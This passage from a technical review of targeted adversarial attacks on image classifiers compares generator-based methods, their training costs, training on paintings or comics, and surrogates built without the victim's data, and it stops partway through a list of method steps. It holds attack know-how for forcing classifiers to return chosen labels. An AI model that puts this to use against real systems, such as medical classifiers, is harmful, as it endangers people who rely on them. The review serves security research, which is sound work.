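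The choice of guiding image also affects success. With great grey owl as the target class, random images gave an average success rate of 57.2%, and two images picked by hand gave 62.6% and 65.1%. Li, Ma and Jiang tried picking images with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text. The images with the highest and lowest scores both did worse than random ones, at 51.2% and 50.8%. An attacker may therefore have to try several guiding images, and has no simple rule for finding a good one.

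### The cost per class

Naseer and colleagues train each target class's TTP generator on 50,000 source images and 1,300 photographs of that class for 20 epochs. Each generator therefore processes 50,000 × 20 = one million source images, and augmented copies double this to two million. Because every batch contains as many target-class photographs as source images, each of the 1,300 photographs appears about 770 times.

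| Target classes | Generators | Source-image presentations, before augmentation | Target-class photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 million | 1,300 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 million | 13,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 million | 130,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 billion | 1.3 million |

The attacker can reuse the 50,000 source images for every class but needs a different set of photographs for each target. Covering all 1,000 classes takes roughly the entire ImageNet training set, so an attacker who doesn't already have ImageNet must find about 1,300 pictures of each new class. Zeng and colleagues point out that TTP also needs a separate generator for each surrogate, so changing the surrogate means training new generators.

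Reported training times are around half a day per class. *Any Target Can be Offense* (2024) gives 13.1 hours for one TTP generator on an Nvidia 4090, a consumer GPU. At that rate, 1,000 generators would take 13,100 hours, or about 18 months on one card. The paper counts the 13.1 hours as one epoch, whereas TTP uses 20, but the two settings may involve similar amounts of work. One pass through the full ImageNet training set covers about 1.28 million images, and TTP's 20 passes through its smaller set cover about a million. For M3D, *S4ST* (2024) reports 10 hours on the same type of GPU to reach 60% success for one class.

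*S4ST* also reports that an iterative attack based on simple image scaling, with no extra data, achieved comparable success in 40 minutes. This comparison is fair for an attacker with a fixed set of images, but a trained generator can perturb new images with little further computation. Li, Ma and Jiang measured 543.5 milliseconds per image for a basic iterative attack and 3.0 for CDA's generator, which has the same architecture as TTP's. If training takes 13.1 hours, the generator saves time only after about 87,000 images for the same target class. At the three seconds per image that Zhao and colleagues reported for an iterative attack on an older GPU, the figure is about 16,000. These are rough estimates because the hardware and attacks differ, but training one generator per class probably saves time only for an attacker who wants tens of thousands of adversarial images for that class.

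The storage needed for separate generators seems manageable, although Zeng and colleagues call both the training time and the storage prohibitive for very large numbers of classes. Li, Ma and Jiang's figures for CDA's generator imply about 7.8 million parameters, if they swapped the column headings for parameters and operations (as printed, the generator would have 32.5 billion parameters). At four bytes per parameter, one generator takes up about 31 megabytes and 1,000 take up about 31 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. AIM's extra modules roughly double the generator's size and raise the time per image to 7.8 milliseconds.

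More recent attacks do not clearly need less training. TTAA trains for 60 epochs over 50,000 images, which comes to three million image presentations per target class. AIM trains for one epoch, but Li, Ma and Jiang describe the training data only as ImageNet. If they mean the full training set, that one epoch involves more image presentations than TTP's 20 epochs combined. TTP can also work with much less training. After one epoch of 50,000 images, a TTP generator transferred better than GAP and CDA did after 20 epochs, at least in the test against the stylised VGG-16.

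According to *S4ST*, studies of these generators usually report ten target classes because each class requires retraining, whereas the standard test set for iterative attacks covers nearly 1,000. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) names this retraining and the need for large amounts of data from the victim's domain as main limits on the generators' use. A generator that covers many classes avoids most of the retraining, and *Any Target Can be Offense* puts the training time of three such designs at 1% to 5% of TTP's.

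## Training one generator for many target classes

A conditional generator takes two inputs: the source image and a description of the target class, known as the condition. The attacker trains it once for a whole list of classes and afterwards switches between them by changing the condition. With $e_c$ for the condition that stands for class $c$, the basic training problem is:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,c}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(f_s(x+G_\theta(x,e_c)),\,c\bigr)\Bigr]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\lVert G_\theta(x,e_c)\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

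Here $\theta$ denotes the generator's parameters, and the average runs over both source images and target classes. At each step, the attacker draws a batch of source images and picks a random target class for each. In a batch of 32 images with eight target classes, each class gets four images on average, and the gradients for all eight classes update the same parameters.

### A class label

C-GSP (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021, *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*) conditions its generator on the target class's number, encoded as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the target class's position and zeros elsewhere. A small network converts this into a learned vector. The generator's first half turns the source image into a feature map, and C-GSP attaches a copy of the learned vector at every position of that map. The second half turns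 the result into a perturbation.

The loss is cross-entropy on the surrogate's output. Training needs no images of the target classes and no labels for the source images, because the surrogate already has an output for each class. The source images have to be real, though. A generator trained on random noise performed poorly even against the surrogate itself.

Two other changes affect how well C-GSP transfers. Most generators clip their output to the perturbation budget, so values beyond the limit have zero gradient. C-GSP instead computes $\delta=\varepsilon\tanh(o)$ from the raw output $o$. With a budget of $\varepsilon=16$, an output of 2 gives a perturbation of 15.4, and the gradient is small but not zero. C-GSP also smooths the perturbation during training, whereas CDA, the earlier per-class generator, smooths it only afterwards, if at all.

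Yang and colleagues trained one C-GSP generator for eight ImageNet classes and compared it with eight CDA generators at a perturbation budget of 16. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, C-GSP averaged 51.1% targeted success on six ordinary victim models, and CDA averaged 45.1%. On three adversarially trained victim models, C-GSP averaged 36.4%, while CDA averaged 1.6% without smoothing and 5.1% with it.

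This doesn't show that sharing a generator across classes doesn't reduce success, because C-GSP also differs from CDA in its output function and smoothing. Smoothing CDA's perturbations after training roughly halved its success on ordinary victim models, so a per-class generator trained with C-GSP's smoothing might do considerably better than either.

### A learned class embedding

A one-hot vector contains no information about which classes resemble each other. ESMA (Easy Sample Matching Attack, 2023), the method of Gao, Qi and colleagues in *Perturbation Towards Easy Samples Improves Targeted Adversarial Transferability*, gives each class a learned vector, or embedding, whose relations to the others match those in the surrogate. Training has four steps:

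1. The attacker runs labelled photographs of every class through the surrogate and averages the logits for each class.
2. The attacker adjusts the embeddings until the distances and cosine similarities between them match those between the average logits, and then freezes them.
3. From each class, the attacker selects "easy" photographs, on which a classifier has a low loss and a small loss gradient. Gao and colleagues call these anchors.
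4. The generator learns to perturb images so that the surrogate's output matches its output for an anchor of the target class.

The loss in the second step has the same form as TTP's neighbourhood loss. It compares the distances between average logits with those between embeddings, does the same for cosine similarities, and includes a penalty that keeps the embeddings from growing without limit. When Gao and colleagues skipped this step, some embeddings ended up close together and the attack was significantly weaker.

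The case for easy photographs rests on a theorem about where two networks agree. For a small region of image space containing $n$ training photographs of one class, Gao and colleagues bound the difference between the two networks' average outputs. The main term of the bound falls roughly as $\sqrt{K/n}$, where $K$ is the number of classes. Networks should therefore agree most where photographs are dense, and a perturbation aimed there should transfer best. But density is hard to measure in a space with 150,528 dimensions, because almost no photographs are close neighbours. They show that low loss and a small gradient tend to accompany high density, and use those instead.

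The direct evidence for anchors is modest. On CIFAR-10, iterative attacks aimed at easy photographs of the target class succeeded 1 to 3 percentage points more often than attacks aimed at random ones, and less than one point more often than attacks using ordinary cross-entropy.

In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained ESMA on the ten classes that Naseer and colleagues had used for TTP, with 1,300 labelled photographs of each. The photographs of each class also served as source images for the other nine. The table gives the targeted success rate in percent, averaged over seven victims, at a budget of 16. The training times are for one Nvidia RTX A5000, and TTP's times appear to cover all ten generators.

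| Surrogate | Ten TTP generators | One C-GSP generator | One ESMA generator | Training hours, TTP / ESMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 43.1 | 36.9 | 51.8 | 26.5 / 22.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 34.7 | 30.2 | 38.9 | 30.5 / 26.8 |
| VGG-19 | 17.2 | 15.5 | 20.3 | 36.5 / 30.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 45.1 | 41.2 | 50.9 | 36.7 / 26.1 |

ESMA beats ten separate TTP generators for every surrogate, but those generators were trained on only 13,000 images instead of the usual 50,000. When attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the TTP generators succeeded on 73.7% of images, while Naseer and colleagues had reported 84.4% for the same classes. ESMA reached 83.9%, about the same as the better-trained TTP generators. ESMA therefore seems to make better use of a small dataset, but these results don't show that it is the stronger attack when data are plentiful.

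Training ESMA takes only about 18% less time than training ten TTP generators, over the four surrogates. With a ResNet surrogate, ESMA makes 300 passes through 13,000 images, and each of the ten TTP generators makes 30. Both approaches therefore process 3.9 million images, counting repeats, and each of the ten classes gets about as much training under ESMA as it would in its own generator. ESMA reduces storage more clearly, with 4.40 million parameters compared with 78.4 million for the ten TTP generators.

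### A text embedding

*CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) proposes CGNC, a generator conditioned on the output of CLIP's text encoder. The attacker inserts the class name into the phrase "a photo of a ...", and the encoder turns the phrase into 512 numbers. CLIP learned from a very large collection of captioned pictures, so these numbers reflect what the class looks like and which other things it resembles.

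The text enters the generator in two places. A small network called the purifier compresses the 512 numbers to 16, and CGNC attaches these to the image features at several stages of the generator's first half. In the second half, two cross-attention layers combine the image features with the full 512 numbers. The loss is again cross-entropy on the surrogate's output. Each new class needs only a name and an output in the surrogate.

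Fang and colleagues trained CGNC for ten epochs on the full ImageNet training set and compared it with C-GSP on the same eight target classes, using all 50,000 validation images. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, CGNC's average success rate across six victim models was 54.1%, compared with 44.3% for C-GSP. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, CGNC averaged 58.8% and C-GSP 39.2%.

They credit the text for this gain, but their own tests suggest it has several causes. The next table shows averages over four victim models, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The C-GSP figure comes from Yang and colleagues' results for the same victims.

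| Generator | Targeted success (%) |
|---|---|
| C-GSP | 47.4 |
| CGNC with one-hot labels and no cross-attention | 57.4 |
| CGNC with text but no cross-attention | 59.2 |
| CGNC with one-hot labels and cross-attention | 54.7 |
| CGNC with text but no purifier | 53.2 |
| Full CGNC | 65.4 |

Replacing labels with text adds almost eleven points with cross-attention, but less than two without it. A version with neither text nor cross-attention already beats C-GSP by ten points, more than half the total gain. Those ten points must come from something else, such as attaching the condition at several stages, training on altered copies of the source images as TTP does, or a different learning rate.

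CGNC needs no photographs of the target classes, but it needs many source images. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, its average success rate on six victim models was 37.9% when Fang and colleagues trained it on a quarter of ImageNet, 45.8% on half, 51.2% on three quarters and 58.4% on all of it. C-GSP rose from 25.7% on a quarter to 40.5% on the full set. A quarter of ImageNet is still about 320,000 photographs, several times as many as TTP uses. If the number of epochs stayed the same, the larger sets also meant more training steps, which may account for part of the gain.

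### A photograph of the target class

Labels, learned embeddings and text prompts refer to classes the attacker has listed before training. GAKer, the method in *Any Target Can be Offense*, instead takes a photograph of the target object and aims to reach classes that were not listed. It extracts features from the photograph and injects them into the generator's intermediate features for the source image. Training keeps the output visually close to the source image while bringing it close to the target object in feature space.

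*Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) describes GAKer as having separate encoders for the source image and the target photograph. The source encoder learns during training, while the frozen surrogate encodes the target photograph. Training uses images from 200 ImageNet classes. AIM also takes a target-class photograph as input, but it trains a separate generator for each class, so the photograph only adds detail about a class that is already fixed.

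GAKer needs one photograph for each new class at the time of the attack. Gonçalves and colleagues point out that using the surrogate as an encoder makes the generator depend on that network's architecture, so training against several surrogates at once is impractical. Their image-conditioned generator, CD-MTA, uses one trainable encoder for both pictures, and they report that it trains about three times faster.

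### What sharing costs in success

Fang and colleagues also compared one generator for eight classes with eight single-class generators, at a budget of 16. The table gives the average targeted success rate (%) on six ordinary victim models. DGTA-PI (2023) is another per-class generator.

| Attack | Generators for eight classes | Inception-v3 surrogate | ResNet-152 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | 8 | 31.1 | 60.1 |
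| DGTA-PI | 8 | 52.8 | 65.4 |
| C-GSP | 1 | 42.7 | 40.5 |
| CGNC | 1 | 52.8 | 58.4 |

With ResNet-152, both per-class methods beat both shared generators, although CGNC trails TTP by less than two points. With Inception-v3, CGNC matches the better per-class method. The Inception-v3 results are less reliable, because Yang and colleagues had reported 46.0% for TTP and 51.1% for C-GSP with the same surrogate and victims. Those figures differ from the table's by more than most of the gaps between methods in the table.

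Yang and colleagues also tested C-GSP on face recognition, altering photographs of 1,000 people to pass as one target identity, and then repeating the test with five targets. Average success on four face recognition models fell from 64.3% with one target to 57.9% with five. Success with DIM, an iterative attack that shares nothing between targets, fell by almost as much, from 32.9% to 27.2%. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from harder identities in the larger group rather than from sharing one generator.

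MAN, a 2019 conditional generator that preceded C-GSP, covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once, and its developers reported that having so many classes made transfer hard. Yang and colleagues found that C-GSP also performs well only for a limited number of classes, and its performance declines beyond that. They therefore divided the 1,000 classes among 20 generators of 50 classes each.

Generators learned better when the classes in a group were dissimilar. To form such groups, Yang and colleagues compare the weights that the surrogate's last layer uses for each class, and sample a group with a probability proportional to the determinant of its similarity matrix. For two classes with similarity $s$, this is:

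$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1&s\\ s&1\end{pmatrix}=1-s^2$$

A pair with similarity 0.1 has a determinant of 0.99, and a pair with similarity 0.9 has a determinant of 0.19, so the dissimilar pair is about five times as likely to end up in the same group.

C-GSP averaged 51.1% when one generator covered eight target classes, and 29.1% over the 1,000 classes when each generator covered 50. The surrogate and victims were the same, but the target classes also changed, so the larger number of classes per generator may not explain the whole drop.

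Fang and colleagues trained a single CGNC generator to target up to 200 classes. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and 200 target classes, CGNC succeeded 14.7 percentage points more often than C-GSP. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, five CGNC generators covering 200 classes each performed about as well across all 1,000 classes as 20 C-GSP generators covering 50 each.

Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to a single generator's limited capacity. Less training per class could also contribute. Ten epochs of ImageNet provide about 12.8 million image presentations, which is 1.6 million per class with eight target classes but only 64,000 per class with 200. If this is part of the cause, longer training would recover some of the loss without adding generators.

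Even 29.1% looked like a large advance in 2021, when the best iterative attack in the same comparison averaged 2.5% and the logit loss 2.0%. All of them used Inception-v3 as the surrogate, with which iterative attacks do especially badly, and those attacks have improved a good deal since. The everywhere attack combined with clean feature mixup averages 26.8% from the same surrogate, though on a different set of victims. C-GSP is still much faster. Yang and colleagues measured about 15 milliseconds per image for its generator and 3,900 for the logit attack.

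### Fine-tuning for one class

An attacker who cares most about one class can fine-tune a trained CGNC generator for it. Fang and colleagues fix the text prompt to that class and train for five more epochs with the same loss. In a variant called masked fine-tuning, they also blank out random patches covering a fifth of the perturbation, for the same reason as TTAA's random dropping.

The table averages the success rate (%) over the eight classes and six victims.

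| Surrogate | Shared CGNC | Ordinary fine-tuning | Masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 52.8 | 60.5 | 70.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 58.4 | 62.4 | 68.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning for a single class keeps the design, surrogate and loss the same, so its gain of four to eight points is the best available estimate of how much CGNC loses by sharing one generator among eight classes. Some of that gain may come from the extra epochs alone. Masking adds more than specialisation does, but because Fang and colleagues trained the shared generator without masks, their results don't completely separate the two effects. A shared generator trained with masks might perform much closer to the masked single-class generators.

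The gain also differs between classes. With ResNet-152, ordinary fine-tuning lowered success for three of the eight classes, while masked fine-tuning raised it for all eight. With Inception-v3, masked fine-tuning still lowered success by two points for one class.

Fine-tuned in this way, CGNC outperforms both TTP and DGTA-PI on average. Fang and colleagues estimate that it also takes over 100 fewer epochs than TTP to train for eight target classes. At 20 epochs per class, TTP's eight generators take 160 epochs, while CGNC takes ten for the shared generator and five for each class, or 50 in all. This reduces training only if an epoch covers the same number of images for both methods. Naseer and colleagues trained TTP on 50,000 source images per epoch, so eight generators would process 8 million images, counting repeats. CGNC would process 64 million in 50 epochs on the full ImageNet training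 set.

### The cost for 1, 8, 100 and 1,000 classes

The table compares the designs using their published settings. It assumes 50 classes per generator for C-GSP, 200 for CGNC and ten for ESMA, which are group sizes that each method's developers used. The totals are calculated because no experiment covered every case. They count one training run per network and four bytes per parameter.

| | 1 class | 8 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
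|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Networks and training runs** | | | | |
| TTP | 1 | 8 | 100 | 1,000 |
| ESMA | 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| C-GSP | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| CGNC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Target-class photographs** | | | | |
| TTP and ESMA | 1,300 | 10,400 | 130,000 | 1.3 million |
| C-GSP and CGNC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Source-image presentations** | | | | |
| TTP | 1 million | 8 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
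| CGNC, ten epochs | 12.8 million | 12.8 million | 12.8 million | 64 million |
| **Storage** | | | | |
| TTP | 31 MB | 251 MB | 3.1 GB | 31 GB |
| ESMA | 18 MB | 18 MB | 176 MB | 1.8 GB |
| C-GSP (estimate) | 31 MB | 31 MB | 63 MB | 0.6 GB |

The estimate for C-GSP assumes that its generator is about as large as TTP's, because both use the same kind of network and C-GSP adds only a few layers for the condition. CGNC adds cross-attention to a similar network, so each of its generators should be somewhat larger. GAKer would need one network in every column. It would also need photographs of its 200 training classes and, during the attack, one photograph for each target class.

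With the settings each method uses, CGNC's shared generator requires far more training than TTP's generator for one target class. The two methods require equal training at about 13 classes. For 1,000 classes, CGNC needs about a sixteenth as many image presentations as TTP, if ten epochs are enough to train a generator for 200 classes. Fine-tuning for all 1,000 classes afterwards would add 6.4 billion presentations and again require a separate network for each class, so it makes sense only for a few classes of special interest.

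The zeros for C-GSP and CGNC leave out the labelled photographs behind the surrogate, which here came from ImageNet, the victims' own training set.

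## Using source images from another domain

Training a generator takes tens of thousands of source images, and an attacker may have none that resemble the victim's training data. Several groups have therefore trained generators on paintings, comics or everyday photographs and then used them to attack ImageNet classifiers. In nearly all of these tests, the surrogate was still trained on ImageNet, so the attacker's task was easier than in the strict cross-domain scenario defined earlier.

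### The relativistic loss

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019) introduced CDA, the per-class generator used as a baseline in the last two sections. Its datasets were about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comic-book images, 10,000 chest X-rays and the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. The basic attack is untargeted, and the generator learns to move the surrogate's prediction away from the label $y$. Since the surrogate can assign $y$ from the clean image, nobody has to label the paintings.

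Ordinary generators of this kind raise the cross-entropy of the perturbed image $x'$ and ignore the surrogate's output for the clean image $x$. CDA subtracts the clean logits first. With $z_k$ for the surrogate's logit for class $k$, the generator maximises:

$$\ell_{rel}=-\log r_y,\qquad r_y=\frac{e^{z_y(x')-z_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x')-z_k(x)}},\qquad \frac{\partial \ell_{rel}}{\partial z_y(x')}=r_y-1$$

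The two losses differ most on images that the generator has hardly affected yet. Suppose the surrogate gives an image's label a probability of 0.99, and the perturbation has no effect yet. The gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to the label's logit is then only -0.01. In the relativistic loss, all the logit differences are zero, so with 1,000 classes $r_y$ is 0.001 and the gradient is -0.999. Once an image fools the surrogate, both gradients are close to -1. With ordinary cross-entropy, images that already fool the surrogate therefore contribute most of each update, while the relativistic loss gives about equal weight to images that don't fool it yet.

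Most of the transfer from paintings to photographs occurs without the relativistic loss, which suggests that the loss plays a smaller role than Naseer, Khan and colleagues claim. They credit it for the transfer between domains, arguing that because it measures a change from the clean image, the generator learns a contrast that does not depend on what the images show. To compare losses, they trained generators on paintings with a ResNet-152 surrogate, then counted how often a perturbation changed the victim's label for an ImageNet photograph. Ordinary cross-entropy changed VGG-16's label 79.2% of the time, and the relativistic loss 87.0%. On DenseNet-121 the figures were 66.5% and 75.2%. The relativistic loss also did better between networks trained on separate halves of ImageNet's classes, so its advantage doesn't seem specific to a change in the kind of picture.

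A simpler explanation is that the same surrogate layers process both paintings and photographs, so a pattern that strongly activates them on one will often do so on the other. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues made perturbations on a plain grey image that pushed many photographs into the target class. The source images seem to serve mainly as varied backgrounds that the pattern must overpower. They can't be completely arbitrary, though, since C-GSP failed when trained on random noise.

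### Changing the images and changing the surrogate

The 2019 paper also includes CheXNet, a DenseNet-121 trained on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia, as a surrogate. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet validation images on which VGG-19's label changed, at a budget of 10. Random noise of the same size changed the label on 23.6% of images.

| Surrogate | ImageNet photographs | Paintings | Comics | Chest X-rays |
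|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, trained on ImageNet | 93.3 | 85.9 | 88.8 | – |
| CheXNet | – | 47.1 | 48.5 | 40.8 |

Replacing the ImageNet photographs with paintings or comics lowers the result by four to seven points, while replacing the surrogate lowers it by about 40. The two surrogates also differ in architecture, which probably accounts for some of the larger drop, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the surrogate's training data matter far more than the source images.

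CheXNet is not fully independent of ImageNet either. Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues built it in 2017 by taking a network already trained on ImageNet and training it further on X-rays. Anything it retained from ImageNet may have helped the attack.

X-rays were the worst source images, even though the surrogate, CheXNet, was specialised for them. At a budget of 16, CheXNet changed ResNet-50's label on 51.8% of images when the source images were comics and on 34.5% when they were X-rays. Noise changed it on 25.8%. X-rays may have done worse because they contain little texture or because there were only a fifth as many of them as comics.

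The success rates of up to about 99% that the abstract reports for generators trained on "Paintings, Cartoons or Medical images" come from paintings and comics. The surrogate was an ImageNet-trained VGG, and the target was either that surrogate or a very similar model. The best result with X-rays is 88.1%, at a perturbation budget of 32, where noise alone reaches 61.1%.

The best choice of source images also depends on the networks. In transfer from VGG-16 to ResNet-152, comics did better than ImageNet (58.2% against 52.6%) and paintings did worse (47.9%). In transfer from Inception-v3 to three adversarially trained networks, at a budget of 16, paintings averaged 69.6%, ImageNet 50.8% and comics 36.5%. This comparison is less reliable because transfer to adversarially trained networks falls as the generator's training goes on. Naseer, Khan and colleagues stopped training early to get the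 best generator for these networks, so some of the differences may come from when they stopped.

All of these results are untargeted. The 2019 paper does give a loss for targeted attacks, which adds the cross-entropy of the perturbed image for the target class to the cross-entropy of the clean image for its own label:

$$\min_\theta\ \ell\bigl(f_s(x'),\,y_t\bigr)+\ell\bigl(f_s(x),\,y\bigr)$$

But the surrogate's parameters are fixed and the clean image doesn't pass through the generator, so the second term is constant and contributes no gradient. The formula as printed therefore trains the generator exactly as plain cross-entropy would. The paper has no table of targeted results. The targeted figures for CDA in earlier sections come from later papers that used it as a baseline.

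### Paintings in a targeted attack

TTP provided the first substantial targeted evidence two years later. Naseer and colleagues trained a second set of TTP generators on paintings, with the same ten target classes and budget of 16, and used them to perturb the same 49,950 ImageNet validation photographs. Only the generators' training images changed. Each cell gives targeted success (%) for generators trained on ImageNet, then for those trained on paintings.

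| Surrogate | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | WideResNet-50-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | – | 45.8 / 45.5 | 45.9 / 42.9 | 27.2 / 26.7 | 32.6 / 31.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 58.9 / 57.9 | – | 68.7 / 71.4 | 57.1 / 55.6 | 56.8 / 53.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.2 / 73.1 | 81.6 / 84.8 | – | 80.6 / 76.3 | 78.3 / 75.9 |

Averaged over the twelve pairs, success is 1.4 points lower with paintings, falling from 59.3% to 57.9%. The largest loss is 5.1 points, from ResNet-50 to VGG-19. In two pairs, paintings raise success by about three points. A smaller test, with 450 source images for each target class, gives a similar result. Paintings raise success in three of six pairs but lower it by 0.9 points on average. Differences of this size may be partly chance, since there is only one figure per pair and no measure of how much results vary between training runs.

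The choice of surrogate and attack method matters much more than the source domain. Against DenseNet-121, a generator trained on paintings succeeds on 45.5% of images with a VGG-19 surrogate and on 84.8% with ResNet-50. The VGG-19 result is still almost three times the 16.3% that CDA reaches with the same surrogate.

Using paintings as source images probably hurt TTP's results so little because the target-class photographs still came from ImageNet. The paintings only had to supply content for the generator to override, and the generator then worked on new photographs.

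### Everyday photographs and comics

Fang and colleagues also trained CGNC on MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes used for object detection, and on the comics dataset from the 2019 paper. They attacked VGG-16 with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, using the usual eight target classes and a budget of 16. When trained on ImageNet, CGNC has a success rate of 63.4% on this pair. The rate fell with both of the other datasets, more so with comics, but stayed well above that of C-GSP.

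CGNC therefore seems more sensitive to the source domain than TTP, but the two experiments perturbed different kinds of images. Naseer and colleagues always perturbed ImageNet photographs in the attack. Fang and colleagues took the 1,000 images to be perturbed from the new dataset as well, so VGG-16 had to classify perturbed comics. That could make the attack harder regardless of the generator's training. For instance, ImageNet has a class called "comic book", and if the victim model confidently assigns an image to that class, the perturbation has more evidence to remove. Unperturbed comics may also land in some target classes more often than photographs do, which would change the chance baseline.

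The datasets also differ in size. The comics dataset has about 50,000 images, roughly 4% of ImageNet. The earlier test with parts of ImageNet showed that CGNC loses much of its success when it has fewer source images, so a large drop with comics could occur even if each comic image were as useful as a photograph. Training CGNC on 50,000 ImageNet photographs would separate the effect of dataset size from that of domain. This problem affects TTP's comparison less, because its ordinary generators already use only 50,000 images.

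### The data-leakage objection

Gonçalves and colleagues argue that these attacks are not really cross-domain because of what they call data leakage. In their view, a cross-domain attack is meant to threaten a model whose training data are private, but the existing targeted methods use the supposedly unknown dataset both to pretrain the surrogate and to compute the generator's loss.

The diagram shows both routes for TTP when its source images are paintings and its target class is goose. [V] marks data from the victim's training set.

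```
Before the attack
  ImageNet training set [V] --> surrogate (then fixed)

Training the generator
  painting --> generator --> perturbed painting --> surrogate --+

+--> loss --> generator update
  ImageNet photograph of a goose [V] -------------> surrogate --+

Attack
  new photograph --> generator --> adversarial example --> victim
```

Everything the generator learns about geese comes through the surrogate and the goose photographs. The paintings contribute nothing about the target class.

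Some of the charges are too broad. Gonçalves and colleagues write that TTP and CGNC use all the images of the unknown dataset to learn the target classes. But with paintings as the source, TTP uses only the photographs of the target class, and CGNC trained on comics uses no ImageNet photographs directly. They also write that CDA relies on ground-truth labels, but the 2019 paper says that its untargeted attack can work without them. Their most important charge, about the surrogate, does apply to TTP and CGNC.

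TTAA is harder to classify because accounts differ on what its surrogate was trained on. Wang, Yang and colleagues criticise attacks that train a surrogate on the victim's data, and their diagram of the cross-domain scenario shows a surrogate trained on paintings. Gonçalves and colleagues, however, list TTAA among the methods whose surrogate learned from the victim's dataset. Even if the diagram is accurate, the second route remains possible because TTAA uses ImageNet photographs of the target class.

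The term "cross-domain" has also become looser over time. The 2019 paper uses it only for an attacker who has no model trained on the victim's data and doesn't know the victim's labels. Only the CheXNet tests were meant to meet that definition, and the paper presents its results with ImageNet surrogates as ordinary black-box attacks. Fang and colleagues describe a scenario in which the attacker knows nothing about the distribution of the victim's training data, but their ResNet-152 surrogate was trained on that same dataset.

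Leakage doesn't invalidate this result, because a useful experiment changes one thing at a time. Naseer and colleagues changed the source images but kept the surrogate and the target-class photographs, so the loss of 1.4 points is good evidence that TTP doesn't need source images from the victim's domain. If they had also replaced the surrogate, either change could have caused a drop in success.

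ImageNet and many networks trained on it are public, so an attacker targeting a classifier built on ImageNet can download a suitable surrogate without stealing anything. The same may hold to some extent when an organisation has fine-tuned a public model on its own data, as in Nafez and colleagues' untargeted attacks on speech recognition.

Neither point supports a claim about private models. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier from scratch on its own scans. An attacker could still train a generator on paintings, but would have no surrogate trained on those scans, and perhaps none with an output for the diagnosis they want the classifier to return. The TTP result can't be used to estimate success here, because the surrogate and the target-class photographs stayed the same.

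Using source images from another domain has limited value. Against an ImageNet classifier, it saves the attacker little effort, since ImageNet photographs are as easy to download as paintings. Against a private classifier, source images are the easiest part to replace, but the attacker still lacks a good surrogate and, for methods such as TTP, examples of the target class.

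## Attacking without the victim's training data or labels

An attacker without the victim's training images can train a surrogate on pictures they collect themselves. If they know most of the victim's class names, the surrogate can still have an output for the target class. If the surrogate's class names also differ from the victim's, the attacker has to aim at something else, such as a related class or a single photograph.

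### Different images, shared class names

In 2020, Inkawhich and colleagues tested the easier case with the two 15-class datasets described earlier, A and B. The datasets share ten class names but contain different images and, for birds, different species. Networks trained on one dataset correctly classified 94% to 97% of its images from the shared classes, but only 81% to 88% of those from the other dataset.

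The attacks transferred from a ResNet-50 to a DenseNet-121 at a perturbation budget of 16. Some acted only on the surrogate's output, while others used the multi-layer Feature Distribution Attack, which moves internal features towards those of the target class. The table gives targeted success in percent. Dataset C is a third subset of ImageNet, with 20 classes.

| Surrogate's training data | Victim's training data | Output layer only | Five internal layers | Internal layers and output |
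|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 21.4 | 75.4 | 78.5 |
| A | B | 11.7 | 61.9 | 63.1 |
| A | A | 19.2 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| B | A | 11.4 | 54.0 | 56.2 |
| All of ImageNet | B | 3.3 | 45.5 | 36.3 |
| A | All of ImageNet | 0.9 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| C | All of ImageNet | 2.7 | 22.4 | 23.9 |

Training the surrogate on separate images lowered the best attack's success by 15 points against victim B and by 22 against victim A. Some of that loss probably came from the separate images showing different species, so an attacker who collected new photographs of the same species might lose less. The choice of attack mattered more than the choice of training images. Even with the victim's own training set, the output-layer attack was only about a third as successful as the feature attack was without it.

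Although the ImageNet surrogate was trained on all of B's training images, it was a worse surrogate for B than the network trained on A, which contains none of those images. One likely reason is that ImageNet's classes are much narrower. To make the victim return "bird", the attacker had to target one species chosen at random, such as the robin. The attack settings also came from earlier ImageNet tests, whereas Inkawhich and colleagues had chosen new layers for the 15-class surrogates. Adding the output term lowered success here, probably because the boundaries between 1,000 narrow classes are largely unrelated to those between 15 broad ones.

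Attacking in the opposite direction, from a surrogate with 15 classes to a victim with 1,000, was much harder, although the scoring was also strict. When the target was "dog", the attack succeeded only if the victim returned one of the five breeds in the surrogate's dog class. Errors spread evenly across the victim's classes would give a success rate of about 0.3%, so the 12.6% achieved is still far above chance.

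### The correspondence matrix

In 2021, Inkawhich and colleagues removed the shared names too, so the surrogate had no output for the target class. Their method depends on the fact that a classifier returns one of its own labels for any picture, including pictures of things it never learned. It has four steps:

1. The attacker passes unperturbed images of every surrogate class through the victim and records the labels it returns.
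2. The attacker counts these labels in a table, the correspondence matrix, with one row for each surrogate class and one column for each victim class.
3. For the chosen target class, the attacker looks down its column for a surrogate class with a high count. This becomes the proxy class.
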